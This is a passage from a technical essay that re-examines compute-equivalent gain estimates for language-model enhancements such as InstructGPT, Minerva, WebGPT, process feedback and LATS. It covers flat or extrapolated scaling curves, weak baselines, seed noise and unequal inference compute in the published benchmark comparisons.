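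Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One of them is what happens if you smash a mirror. They counted an answer as true if it avoided any false statement, so "I have no comment" counts as true. For that reason they also recorded how many answers were both true and informative. Plain GPT-3 scored as follows:

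| Parameters | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |

The larger models were clearly less truthful. On the stricter measure, the score rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, then stayed flat or fell slightly over a 130-fold increase in size.

Truthfulness fell with size partly because small models more often gave vague answers that asserted nothing false. The share of informative answers rose from 73% to 98% with size. But Lin and colleagues think the main reason is that larger models are better at reproducing their training text, including the falsehoods that people often repeat. The smallest GPT-3's answer to the mirror question was that you can't see anything in the mirror, and the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. *Inverse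 Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, lists TruthfulQA as a case of unwanted imitation.

#### What happens to the CEG

The survey's lower bound requires only that a small enhanced model beat a large plain one. The InstructGPT comparison uses a model with 1.3 billion parameters and plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. In Lin and colleagues' tests, however, plain GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters already beat the 175-billion version on both measures. An enhancement with no effect would have received a CEG of "over 130" on this benchmark. Applied to the 350-million model, it would have received "over 500" for truthfulness.

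The 220 for WebGPT has the same defect. Davidson and colleagues observed that turning the 760-million-parameter model into WebGPT improved it more than scaling it up to 175 billion parameters. But Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that plain GPT-3's share of true and informative answers did not increase with model size. Almost any improvement is larger than a gain of zero, so the 220 is just the ratio between the largest and smallest models compared.

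A fitted curve gives an equally absurd answer in the opposite direction. In Lin and colleagues' data, truthfulness falls by about 6 points for every tenfold increase in the size of plain GPT-3. The best WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, about 55 points more than plain GPT-3 of the same size. With these numbers, the usual formula gives a CEG of about one billionth, even though everyone agrees that the change is an improvement. The lower-bound method gives more than 220, and the two methods normally differ by only a modest factor.

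The best WebGPT model gave true and informative answers to 54% of the questions, compared with 18% for plain GPT-3 of the same size, or 21% with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Some of that difference may come from the extra answers WebGPT generated and the web pages it could read, which is a separate problem. But a gain of more than 30 points is easy to understand as it is, and converting it into training compute makes it less clear.

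#### Questions chosen to defeat the comparison model

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA against one model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They tested draft questions on it and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used that experience to write another 380 without testing them. So both of the survey's TruthfulQA figures compare a small enhanced model with the model the questions were designed against. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the language model Gopher, points out that designing the questions this way lowers that model's score.

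The filtering doesn't fully explain the downward trend. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion version, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a related family that wasn't used in the filtering, also became less truthful with size. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests. This suggests that the trend comes from the misconceptions themselves rather than the phrasing of the questions.

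Lin and colleagues report that scores on a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA later began to rise with model size again, for the biggest versions of Gopher, InstructGPT and an Anthropic model. The slope was very shallow, however. They extended the line for InstructGPT and found that a model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as the largest GPT-3, would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person. They expect real progress to be faster, but on such a curve any technique that lifted the score to 48% would get a multiplier in the hundreds of millions. A CEG is useful only if the slope is steep enough that the noise in the scores doesn't swamp it.

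The survey reports a multiplier of over 130 for InstructGPT on two other benchmarks, the summarising tests CNN/DM and TL;DR. Those figures could be sounder, but only if larger versions of plain GPT-3 summarise noticeably better than smaller ones. Davidson and colleagues don't discuss whether they do, so readers would need to check that before quoting the figures.

### Curves extended too far, or drawn through two points

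The survey's highest figures are for Minerva, introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Its smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the two hardest benchmarks, MATH and a set of university course problems called OCWCourses. That comparison gives the bound of 67.

The straight line that Davidson and colleagues fitted to PaLM's scores gave these estimates:

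| Benchmark | CEG of fine-tuning | CEG with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 |

Even if the calculation started from PaLM's smallest model, a CEG of 1,700 corresponds to a plain model with 25 times the compute of the largest PaLM, and a CEG of 1.2 million to one with about 18,000 times as much. The line was fitted without data from anywhere near either level of compute.

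The exponent makes the problem worse. On a straight line, a CEG of 1.2 million takes only about 1.9 times as many points as a CEG of 1,700. Majority voting multiplied the CEG by 700, even though it added slightly fewer points on MATH than fine-tuning did. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the straight line probably doesn't capture how scores grow.

The likely reason is that most benchmark curves are S-shaped. Lewkowycz and colleagues note that general language models had struggled with this kind of mathematics, so PaLM's scores probably lay near the flat bottom of the curve. A straight line through points there is too shallow because it misses the steep part that comes later. If a plain model scores 3% and its odds of a correct answer triple with every tenfold increase in compute, it will score 8.5% with 10 times the compute and 45.5% with 1,000 times. A straight line through the first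 two scores would put the compute needed for 45.5% at about 55 million times the original instead of 1,000 times.

The bound of 67 is the better figure because it needs no such line, but it also has a weakness. Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so the 540-billion-parameter model was trained on no more mathematics than the 8-billion one, while Minerva was trained on additional mathematics. The comparison shows that extra parameters are a poor substitute for well-formatted mathematical text, which is probably an important finding. It is weaker evidence of how much PaLM would have gained from 67 times more compute if Google had used part of it to train on more text. On GSM8K and the MMLU questions, where PaLM's curve was steeper relative to the gain, the CEG from fine-tuning is 5. That estimate falls within the range of the data, since Minerva with 62 billion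 parameters did slightly worse than PaLM with 540 billion.

#### Process feedback

The figure of about 8 for process feedback may be more reliable than Minerva's, even though it comes from a line through just two points. Process feedback is a way to train verifiers, which are models that judge candidate solutions to MATH problems. The developer rates every step of the reasoning instead of checking only the final answers.

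With verifiers trained on final answers, a smaller model solved 52% of the problems, and a larger one, with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute, solved 72%. Step-by-step ratings added about 8 points, or 8/20 of the 20-point gap, which is why the earlier calculation used 200^(8/20).

The enhanced score of about 60% lies between the two plain scores, so the estimate doesn't require extending the line beyond the data. As a result, moderate errors have moderate effects. The CEG would be 5 if the gain was really 6 points, and 14 if it was 10. It would be 17 if the larger model's advantage was 15 points, and 5 if it was 25. The factor of 200 is only a rough estimate, but an error there matters even less, since a factor of 100 would still give a CEG of 6. Two points can't show the shape of the curve, but over such a short distance the shape can have only a limited effect on the estimate.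 The CEG of 400 for the LATS scaffold also rests on a two-point line, but its gain was more than twice the difference between the two plain scores, so the line had to be extended well beyond the data, where errors aren't limited in this way.

The more serious problem is that the two models differed in more than compute. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the source of the data, describes large-scale and small-scale experiments as separate regimes. In the large-scale experiments, the verifiers that learned from final answers and those that learned from rated steps had training sets that were "not directly comparable". The researchers ran the small-scale experiments to compare the two methods more cleanly, which makes the gain of 8 points fairly trustworthy. But Davidson and colleagues got the slope by comparing a small-scale verifier with a large-scale one, so the 20 points may include the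 effect of different training data as well as compute.

The survey also takes the gain and its cost from different experiments. The gain comes from the small-scale ones, in which a large model supplied the ratings in place of people. The smaller model was therefore learning from a much more capable one, as Orca did. The cost estimate, which covers 800,000 human judgements, is for the large-scale work.

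The evidence seems to support a CEG of somewhere between 4 and 20 for one benchmark and one pair of models. Recalculation can't replace the further test of how methods similar to Minerva and process feedback fared when other groups tried them.

### Comparisons of the wrong things

The survey's other figure for WebGPT, 13, isn't affected by the problem with TruthfulQA. But as described earlier, it measures the gain from extra demonstrations for a model that can already browse, though the summary table lists it as the gain from teaching a model to browse.

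There was no simple way to make the right comparison with the same data. Nakano and colleagues explain that a model straight from pre-training can't use the browser at all, because it hasn't learned the format of the commands. WebGPT has to be compared instead with plain GPT-3 answering from memory, at several sizes, on questions where size helps. The main test compared WebGPT's answers with answers written by people, using questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. These results suggest that the system worked well, but they include no scaling curve for plain models. Plain GPT-3 does appear at several sizes on TruthfulQA, but its scores there don't improve with size. The survey therefore has no usable CEG for web browsing.

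#### InstructGPT's 3,900

The highest figure in the survey's summary table has several of these faults. OpenAI's researchers scored each version of the model by how often people preferred its output to that of a fixed reference, the 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time over plain GPT-3 and 71% of the time over GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt.

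Comparing the small InstructGPT directly with the large GPT-3 gives a CEG of over 130. The 3,900 figure comes from multiplying separate bounds for the two stages of training, 30 for demonstrations and 130 for human ratings.

Multiplying the bounds is valid only if plain GPT-3's curve continues as the same straight line far beyond its largest model. A CEG of 3,900 from the 1.3-billion-parameter model implies a plain model with about 30 times the compute of the largest GPT-3, which nobody had tested. This is the same kind of extrapolation as Minerva's, but without a fitted line to show it. Multiplying the bounds also fits poorly with Davidson and colleagues' own suspicion that the gains from several enhancements don't multiply in full.

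The curve itself is suspiciously flat. According to the survey, giving GPT-3 a better prompt improved its win rate by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Counting the better prompt as another stage would make the combined multiplier 130 × 30 × 130, or about 500,000. Since three successive changes each improved the win rate by more than a 30-fold or 130-fold increase in size did, the natural conclusion is that size has very little effect on it. This is unsurprising, because pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and a larger model that does this better may still ignore the instruction.

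The win rate also favours InstructGPT because InstructGPT was trained to raise it. A reader who wants to know whether people prefer InstructGPT's answers can rely on the win rates of 71% and 85%, and the multiplier of 3,900 adds no further information about that preference.

These flaws also weaken the evidence that combining enhancements brings large benefits. Davidson and colleagues infer such benefits, with little confidence, because their highest CEGs all come from combinations: 2,400 for Minerva with voting, 220 for WebGPT with answer selection and 3,900 for InstructGPT. But in each of these cases the plain models' curve was either flat or extrapolated far past the data, and either flaw could have produced the high figures without any special benefit from the combination.

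## Were the models without the enhancement tested at their best?

A plain model's score depends on how carefully researchers test it, as well as on how its developers trained it. Researchers who introduce a technique have a strong incentive to test the enhanced model properly, but less incentive to look for faults in their test of the plain model.

The invented model from earlier scores 40, a plain model with ten times the compute scores 55, and the enhancement raises the first model's score to 52, for a CEG of 6.3. Suppose the grading program misread some of the plain models' answers, and proper testing raises both their scores by 8 points, to 48 and 63. Ten times the compute still adds 15 points, but the enhancement's gain falls from 12 points to 4, and the CEG falls to 10^(4/15), or about 1.8.

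That calculation assumes the grader could read all of the enhanced model's answers. If the enhanced model had also lost 8 points to the same fault, its corrected score would be 60 and the CEG would still be 6.3. Under-elicitation therefore inflates the CEG when the enhancement also repairs the fault, for instance when fine-tuning trains the model to write answers in a form the grader can read. The error is larger if only the larger plain model loses points. If it scores 47 instead of 55, the slope falls to 7 and the CEG rises to about 52.

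### How a baseline loses points

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) varied the test conditions for nine small reasoning models without changing the models. Their results illustrate several of the common faults.

- **Wrong prompt template.** Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations with fixed markers around each turn, and these models do worse when the markers are missing. Some plain models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without them, so using one template for every model isn't neutral.
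- **Unreadable answers.** A grading program usually looks for the final answer in a set form, often inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. It may mark a correct answer as wrong if the model writes it elsewhere.
- **Poor temperature.** Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token. Changing it moved scores by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but less stable results.
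- **Cut-off outputs.** Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the tester sets a low limit, the model runs out of space and gets no credit.
- **No examples.** Without solved examples in the prompt, a plain model may not produce anything that looks like an answer.

Even the computer used for testing affects the score. The same model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters on AIME'24, the 30 questions from the 2024 round of an American mathematics competition.

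A baseline can also lose points by declining to answer. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models on factual questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning-trained model of the same family and size left only 63. On the questions both attempted, they scored 17.4% and 17.1%. The reasoning model could still get a higher overall score by guessing more often. However, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did beat its chat model V3 on the questions both attempted, by 34.6% to 27.5%.

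### Are solved examples part of the test?

The survey's figure of 26 for few-shot prompting may partly reflect this kind of fault, because only the smaller of the two GPT-3 models compared had solved examples in its prompt. Both were base models, meaning models straight from pre-training. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, testers used to put examples in the prompt because base models "can't take a bare or formatted question". The comparison may therefore reflect how badly a bare prompt tests the larger model more than it reflects the value of compute.

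The figure of 26 is correct by the definition of the CEG if the examples count as an enhancement. But if they are part of competent testing, every plain model should have them, and there is no enhancement left to measure. The survey's much lower figure of about 2 on two question-answering tests is easier to explain if the examples are part of competent testing, because the form of the answer is probably more obvious on those tests. InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 was also smaller when GPT-3 had examples, which suggests that examples and fine-tuning provide some of the same benefit.

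Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, make a more radical objection. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not that text is correct. They compare testing a base model's reasoning to grading a tumour classifier on guessing the patient's sex. Better training text doesn't remove the problem, because good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes. A base model might follow "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, and that would be a good continuation of the text.

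Correct answers can also be accidental. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by discarding the name that has occurred twice. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", without any logic. Chan and colleagues conclude that we can't assume that a base model's outputs are attempts to answer the question correctly, or that findings about base models apply to models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

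This argument is about principle, so we can't use it to work out how many points a given baseline has lost. It also doesn't seem to justify discarding base-model scores altogether, since solved examples can make a correct answer the most likely continuation. But it does affect how we interpret a CEG. Fine-tuning a base model can make it start answering questions and can make it better at answering them, and only the improvement in its answers is much like what extra pre-training provides.

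Scores reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that the first effect can be very large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems taken from MATH, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 3.3%, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of it scored 57.5%. For the models with 7 billion parameters, the scores were 64.6% and 77.1%. The smaller base model probably knew more mathematics than it showed, because the test included no solved examples, even though the study was designed to measure such models fairly.

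### Seven reinforcement-learning papers and their baselines

In 2025, several widely shared papers reported that reinforcement learning could greatly improve a model's performance in mathematics with little or no outside feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and is updated to make rewarded attempts more likely. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the scores that seven of these papers reported for models before this training with the scores in Alibaba's official releases or in the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

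*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a second-hand account by Baobao Algorithm Notes, reports that most of the papers it covers gave a baseline well below other measurements of the same model. In "quite a few cases", the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested correctly. Better prompts, answer formats and sampling settings could have achieved as much in those cases as the training did. The table lists the faults described in the account, though the details need some caution because they are second-hand.

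| What the model learned from | Alleged fault in the baseline | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random, incorrect and other spurious rewards | Score about 15 points too low | Gain from random rewards falls to roughly 5 points |
| Its own confidence | Answers not in the format the grader needed | Correct baseline is higher than the trained model |
| One problem with a known answer | Very low temperature, and different settings for the two models | Comparison is invalid |
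| Its own certainty (the INTUITOR method) | No solved examples and a poor answer format | Official score of the untrained model is as high or higher |
| The probability it gives to a reference answer (VeriFree) | Temperature of 0, which Alibaba's documentation for Qwen3 advises against | Advantage may come from the settings |
| Reduced randomness in its own output | Very low temperature | Gain is inflated |
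| Agreement among its own answers | Score well below other measurements, probably because of test settings | Gain is uncertain |

The corrections vary in size. In the published result, training on one problem raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters from 36.0% to 73.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the model at 51.7% before that training. Against that baseline, the gain is about 22 points instead of 38, which is still large for one training problem.

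For spurious rewards, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, compares the reported baseline of 49.4% with the independent 64.3% and subtracts the difference from each gain. About 15 of the original 28.8 points remain for correct rewards, and almost nothing remains for rewarding the model merely for putting its answer in a box. (Why random rewards help at all is still in dispute, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026).)

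#### A weakness in the method

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models. A better test might have raised the trained models' scores too, in which case subtracting 15 points from the gain would understate it. Some of their comparisons were also between a trained model tested without examples and an untrained model tested with them. They concede that this is "not fully fair", but argue that training for reasoning should at least improve scores more than adding a few examples, which requires no training.

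The adjusted gain of about 14 or 15 points for correct rewards agrees closely with an independent check. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that developers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, using the same procedure for all of them. The three models scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the original model's 64.3%. The adjusted gains for random and incorrect rewards have no such support, so I would treat them as rough guesses.

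The scores of the two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math also allow a rough conversion into training compute. In the criticised papers, the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters scored 36.0% and 49.4% without the enhancement, while their standardised scores are 51.7% and 64.3%. Proper testing raises both by about 15 points, much as in the invented example. If the two models saw the same amount of text, the larger one used about 4.7 times as much compute. Its gain of 28.8 points over the low baseline then gives a CEG of 4.7^(28.8/13.4), or about 28, while its gain of 13.9 points over the standardised baseline gives 4.7^(13.9/12.6), or about 5.5. Neither estimate is reliable, because both extend a line through only two data points beyond the data, but nearly all of the fivefold difference between them comes from the baseline.

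#### Replies and revisions

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that wrote the spurious-rewards paper, reports that the paper's results hold across several prompts. The team also found that filling the prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt they tried, including the one used by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the score by 15 points.

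The reply supports the critics on one point, because changing the prompt gave almost as large a gain as the paper reported for random rewards. But it also casts doubt on the idea of a single correct baseline. If placeholder text beats the standard prompt, then 64.3% isn't the model's best score either. Searching for the best prompt on the test questions would introduce the opposite bias, since the winning prompt would owe part of its score to luck. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests, which limits the advantage from luck.

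The published gains have also changed between versions. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by a co-author when the work first appeared, gives gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. The version for the 2026 ICML conference, *Spurious Rewards*, gives 21.4 and 29.1. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training from a model's own confidence, went through four versions between 28 May and 27 June 2025. Anyone who quotes a gain from these papers should say which version it comes from.

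### Thirty questions and one run

A baseline can score low by chance as well as because of poor testing. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on different runs. The random seed, a number that starts the random process, determines which score a researcher gets.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times on AIME'24, on MATH-500, and on the 40 questions of another competition, AMC'23. They report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. That seems high compared with their main results, where it is mostly 3 to 7 points on AIME'24, so the 15 may describe the gap between the best and worst runs. Each AIME question is worth 3.3 points, and even with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, single runs of two equally good models will differ by 7 points or more about 30% of the time. With the invented slope of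 15 points, a lucky 7-point difference would give a useless technique a CEG of about 3.

Averaging ten runs reduces that standard deviation from 4.8 to about 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small tests. But more runs don't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. For a model that scores around 29%, a different set of 30 equally hard questions could easily move the average by another 7 points. Part of that error cancels out when two models answer the same questions, but the full error applies when someone treats the result as a measure of general mathematical ability.

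For their main comparison, they tested a larger group of models on six mathematics benchmarks, with ten runs on the three smallest benchmarks and three on the rest. They used suitable settings and templates for each model. The table shows AIME'24 scores for five models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill, which scored 28.7% in the retest. Tu and colleagues later retested three of the five, averaging 32 runs.

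| Model | Originally reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | |

Here the trained models' scores fell on retesting, so the problem isn't confined to baselines. Open-RS3's gain over R1-Distill shrank from 18 points to 1. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the reported score is more than three standard deviations above the retested average, and even the best of 20 runs would typically be less than two standard deviations above it. The original test probably used different settings as well. The two retests agree to within about 3 points, which is reassuring because both differ much more from some of the original reports.

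### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most of the reinforcement learning applied to R1-Distill brought no meaningful improvement. The exception was DeepScaleR, which gained 8 points on both AIME'24 and AIME'25.

Their verdict may be slightly too harsh on FastCuRL. They illustrate it by showing that the improvements fall within the spread of R1-Distill's scores across runs. But an average of ten runs has only about a third of the error of a single run, so FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points on AIME'24 is too large to be seed noise. It also gained about 4 points on OlympiadBench, a larger test on which scores hardly varied between runs. These gains are probably real, though at most about half the size the developers reported.

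Reinforcement learning did better when it started from base models. The three models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math gained 10 to 15 points on OlympiadBench, as well as improving on MATH-500. On AIME'24 they gained 2 to 10 points, but on AIME'25 the changes ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the improvement was partly specific to the older questions.

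Most of these models still did no better overall than the instruction-tuned versions Alibaba had already released. The main exception was Open Reasoner Zero, trained from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it beat the instruction-tuned model on every benchmark, but their results show it 3 points behind on one, a set of science and mathematics problems from the Minerva paper.

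Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, held up best. OpenThinker, an instruction-tuned model further fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, improved on its starting model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. Its successor, OpenThinker2, did much better on both competitions but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500, so even these gains depend on the test.

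These results don't show that fine-tuning works better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker learned from a far more capable model, so its gain includes the benefit of that model's training compute, as Orca's did. R1-Distill had already been through this kind of fine-tuning, which raised its AIME'24 score from 11.3% to 28.7%, so reinforcement learning started from a model that had already made the easier gains.

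Tu and colleagues (revised May 2026) give a less gloomy picture of the trained models' scores. They compared 14 reported scores with their own standardised measurements. Eight were too high and six too low, with a median overstatement of only 1.3 points. Six of the seven scores on AIME'24 were too high, by up to 16 points. The comparison covered trained models, so it can't show how inaccurate the baseline scores were. Tu and colleagues still regard reinforcement learning as effective for tasks with checkable answers, but think claims about improved reasoning should remain provisional until researchers test the trained and baseline models under the same conditions.

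None of the techniques in these studies appears in the 2023 survey, so the corrections don't apply directly to any of its rows. But the survey has little protection against the same faults, because its rule of using the best plain baseline in each paper helps only if the paper's authors tested a good one.

### Which baseline is the right one?

One reasonable argument for keeping the weaker baselines is that most people don't search for the best temperature or write several prompts before they ask a question. If training makes a model give clear, complete answers under ordinary conditions, users benefit, even if an expert could have got the same answers from the old model. Safety evaluators may also test a model with ordinary settings, and they need to know how much better someone else could make it perform.

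This argument works for baselines that reflect how people really use a model. It doesn't justify testing a model at a temperature that the developer's documentation warns against, or with a grader that rejects correct answers because they aren't in a box, since a user could still read them. The argument also supports a claim about usefulness, while a CEG is a claim about training compute, and it is odd to compare a corrected answer format with more pre-training.

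The choice of baseline changes what a comparison measures. In an extreme case, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, gave base models 1,024 attempts at each problem, and at least one attempt was correct for nearly every question in MATH-500 and AIME'24. The table lists the choices of baseline for MATH-500, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math where a score is available for it. The trained model is the one trained with correct rewards, which scored about 78%.

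| Baseline | Score | Gain from training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model as the technique's developers tested it | 49% | 29 points | How much did scores rise under these test conditions? |
| Untrained model under a standardised test | 64% | 14 points | Does the training add anything beyond better testing? |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 83% | −5 points | Is the technique better than what is already available? |
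| Base models with 1,024 attempts | nearly 100% | none | Could the model already produce a correct answer at all? |

The scores come from different laboratories, so the gains are approximate. The last row can't be fairly compared with a model that answers once, because someone has to recognise the correct attempt among a thousand. But it suggests that training mostly makes correct answers more frequent, rather than making new ones possible.

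For a CEG, the second baseline is the most suitable, provided that the larger plain models are tested with the same care. A regulator setting a safety buffer has to start from the evaluator's own test. If the evaluator used a bare prompt and default settings, the buffer should cover the whole gap between that score and the enhanced one. If the evaluator already used examples, the right template and a sensible temperature, adding a published multiple based on a weak baseline would count the gains from those choices twice.

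## Did the enhanced systems get more inference compute or more information?

Even when careful testing gives the plain model a fair score, the comparison can be unequal. The plain model usually gets one attempt at each question, while the enhanced system may get a hundred. The enhanced system may also be able to run its code or even receive a signal that its last answer was wrong.

The CEG does not account for the extra attempts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that verification uses 200 times the usual inference compute, Minerva's voting uses more than 64 times on the two harder tests, and the LATS scaffold uses about 80 times on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems.

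Their discussion of AlphaCode includes a case where inference compute is the only enhancement that differs. With the same selection techniques, the 300-million-parameter version did better with a million candidate programs per problem than the 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand. The larger version had about 100 times the training compute, so producing more candidates has a CEG above 100. The selection techniques, which took research to develop, have a CEG of about 6.

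These inference multipliers are relative to the same model's usual compute, but a smaller model uses less compute per token, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. In the verification result, the larger model was about 26 times the size of the smaller one, so 200 times the smaller model's usual compute is only about 8 times what the larger model used. The smallest Minerva, voting over 64 answers, would use about as much compute as the largest PaLM answering once. The imbalance is moderate for verification, may be absent for Minerva, and is much larger for LATS.

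### How Reflexion and LATS use the model

Both scaffolds let a model learn from failed attempts without further training. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) have the model attempt a task and check the result. If it fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt.

LATS adds a search over alternatives. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted the method from Monte Carlo tree search, which programs use to play Go. The scaffold keeps a tree of partial attempts and repeats these steps:

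1. Start at the root and move down the tree, choosing the most promising branch at each level.
2. Have the model propose several next actions, and carry them out.
3. Have the model score each result, and raise the score of actions it proposed more than once.
4. Continue from the best one until the attempt ends.
5. Update the value of every step on the path according to the outcome.
6. If the attempt failed, have the model write a reflection for later attempts.

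The first step uses a standard formula for the priority of a branch s with parent p:

UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V is the estimated value of the branch, N counts visits, and w is a constant. The first term favours branches that have gone well, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried.

On HumanEval, each action is a complete program, so LATS skips the fourth step. It writes five programs a round for up to eight rounds and submits the one with the highest value. Davidson and colleagues counted two model calls for each of the 40 programs, or 80 in total. Lifland and colleagues calculated 8 × (4 × 5 + 1), or 168, and report that the LATS developers confirmed this figure. At 168, LATS exceeds the hundredfold limit in their own definition of a post-training enhancement. Eight rounds is also small by current standards, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*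 (2026) suggests a budget of 50 to 200.

### Which GPT-4 did LATS beat?

The survey's CEG of "over 10" for LATS comes from HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than plain GPT-4, which Davidson and colleagues estimated had ten times the training compute. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9% in the first version of the LATS paper. But Lifland and colleagues found four papers that reported a score for plain GPT-4: 67, 80, 82 and 87%. The LATS score is higher than the first three but 0.1 points below the fourth, so the survey's method gives no bound of 10 with the 87% baseline.

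The LATS scores have also fallen. In the version published in 2024, GPT-3.5 with LATS scores 83.8%, and GPT-4 with LATS scores 92.7%, down from 94.4%. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran the LATS code five times and got averages of 80.4% with GPT-3.5 and 88.0% with GPT-4. They also found that the original evaluation had marked some incorrect programs as correct. At 80.4%, GPT-3.5 with LATS beats the second-lowest GPT-4 baseline by less than one problem and trails the two highest.

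An S-shaped curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted to the HumanEval scores of models from GPT-Neo to GPT-4 gives a point estimate for GPT-4 itself. On that curve, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the odds of a correct program by about 3.2. The table shows the CEG of LATS, calculated from the curve, for each combination of baseline and LATS score.

| Plain GPT-4 | LATS 94.4% (first version) | LATS 92.7% (2024 version) | LATS 88.0% (rerun) |
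|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 66 | 38 | 13 |
| 80% | 17 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 82% | 13 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 87% | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |

Lifland and colleagues' figure of about 20 matches the first version with a baseline of 79%, the average of the four baselines. The 67% baseline is OpenAI's own early figure, and the three later papers all got at least 80%, so the top row is probably too high. The other rows range from about 1 to 17. Every value also relies on extending the curve beyond GPT-4, the model with the most training compute in the data.

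### The 400 on HotpotQA

The survey's CEG of about 400 for LATS comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from two or more Wikipedia articles. It equals 10^(39/15), where 39 is the difference in percentage points between the best LATS score, 71%, and the 32% scored by ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a search tool.

The 71% score comes from a combined system that first tries to answer from memory and switches to the search tool if that fails. LATS with the search tool alone scored 63%, which reduces the gain to 31 points and the CEG to about 120.

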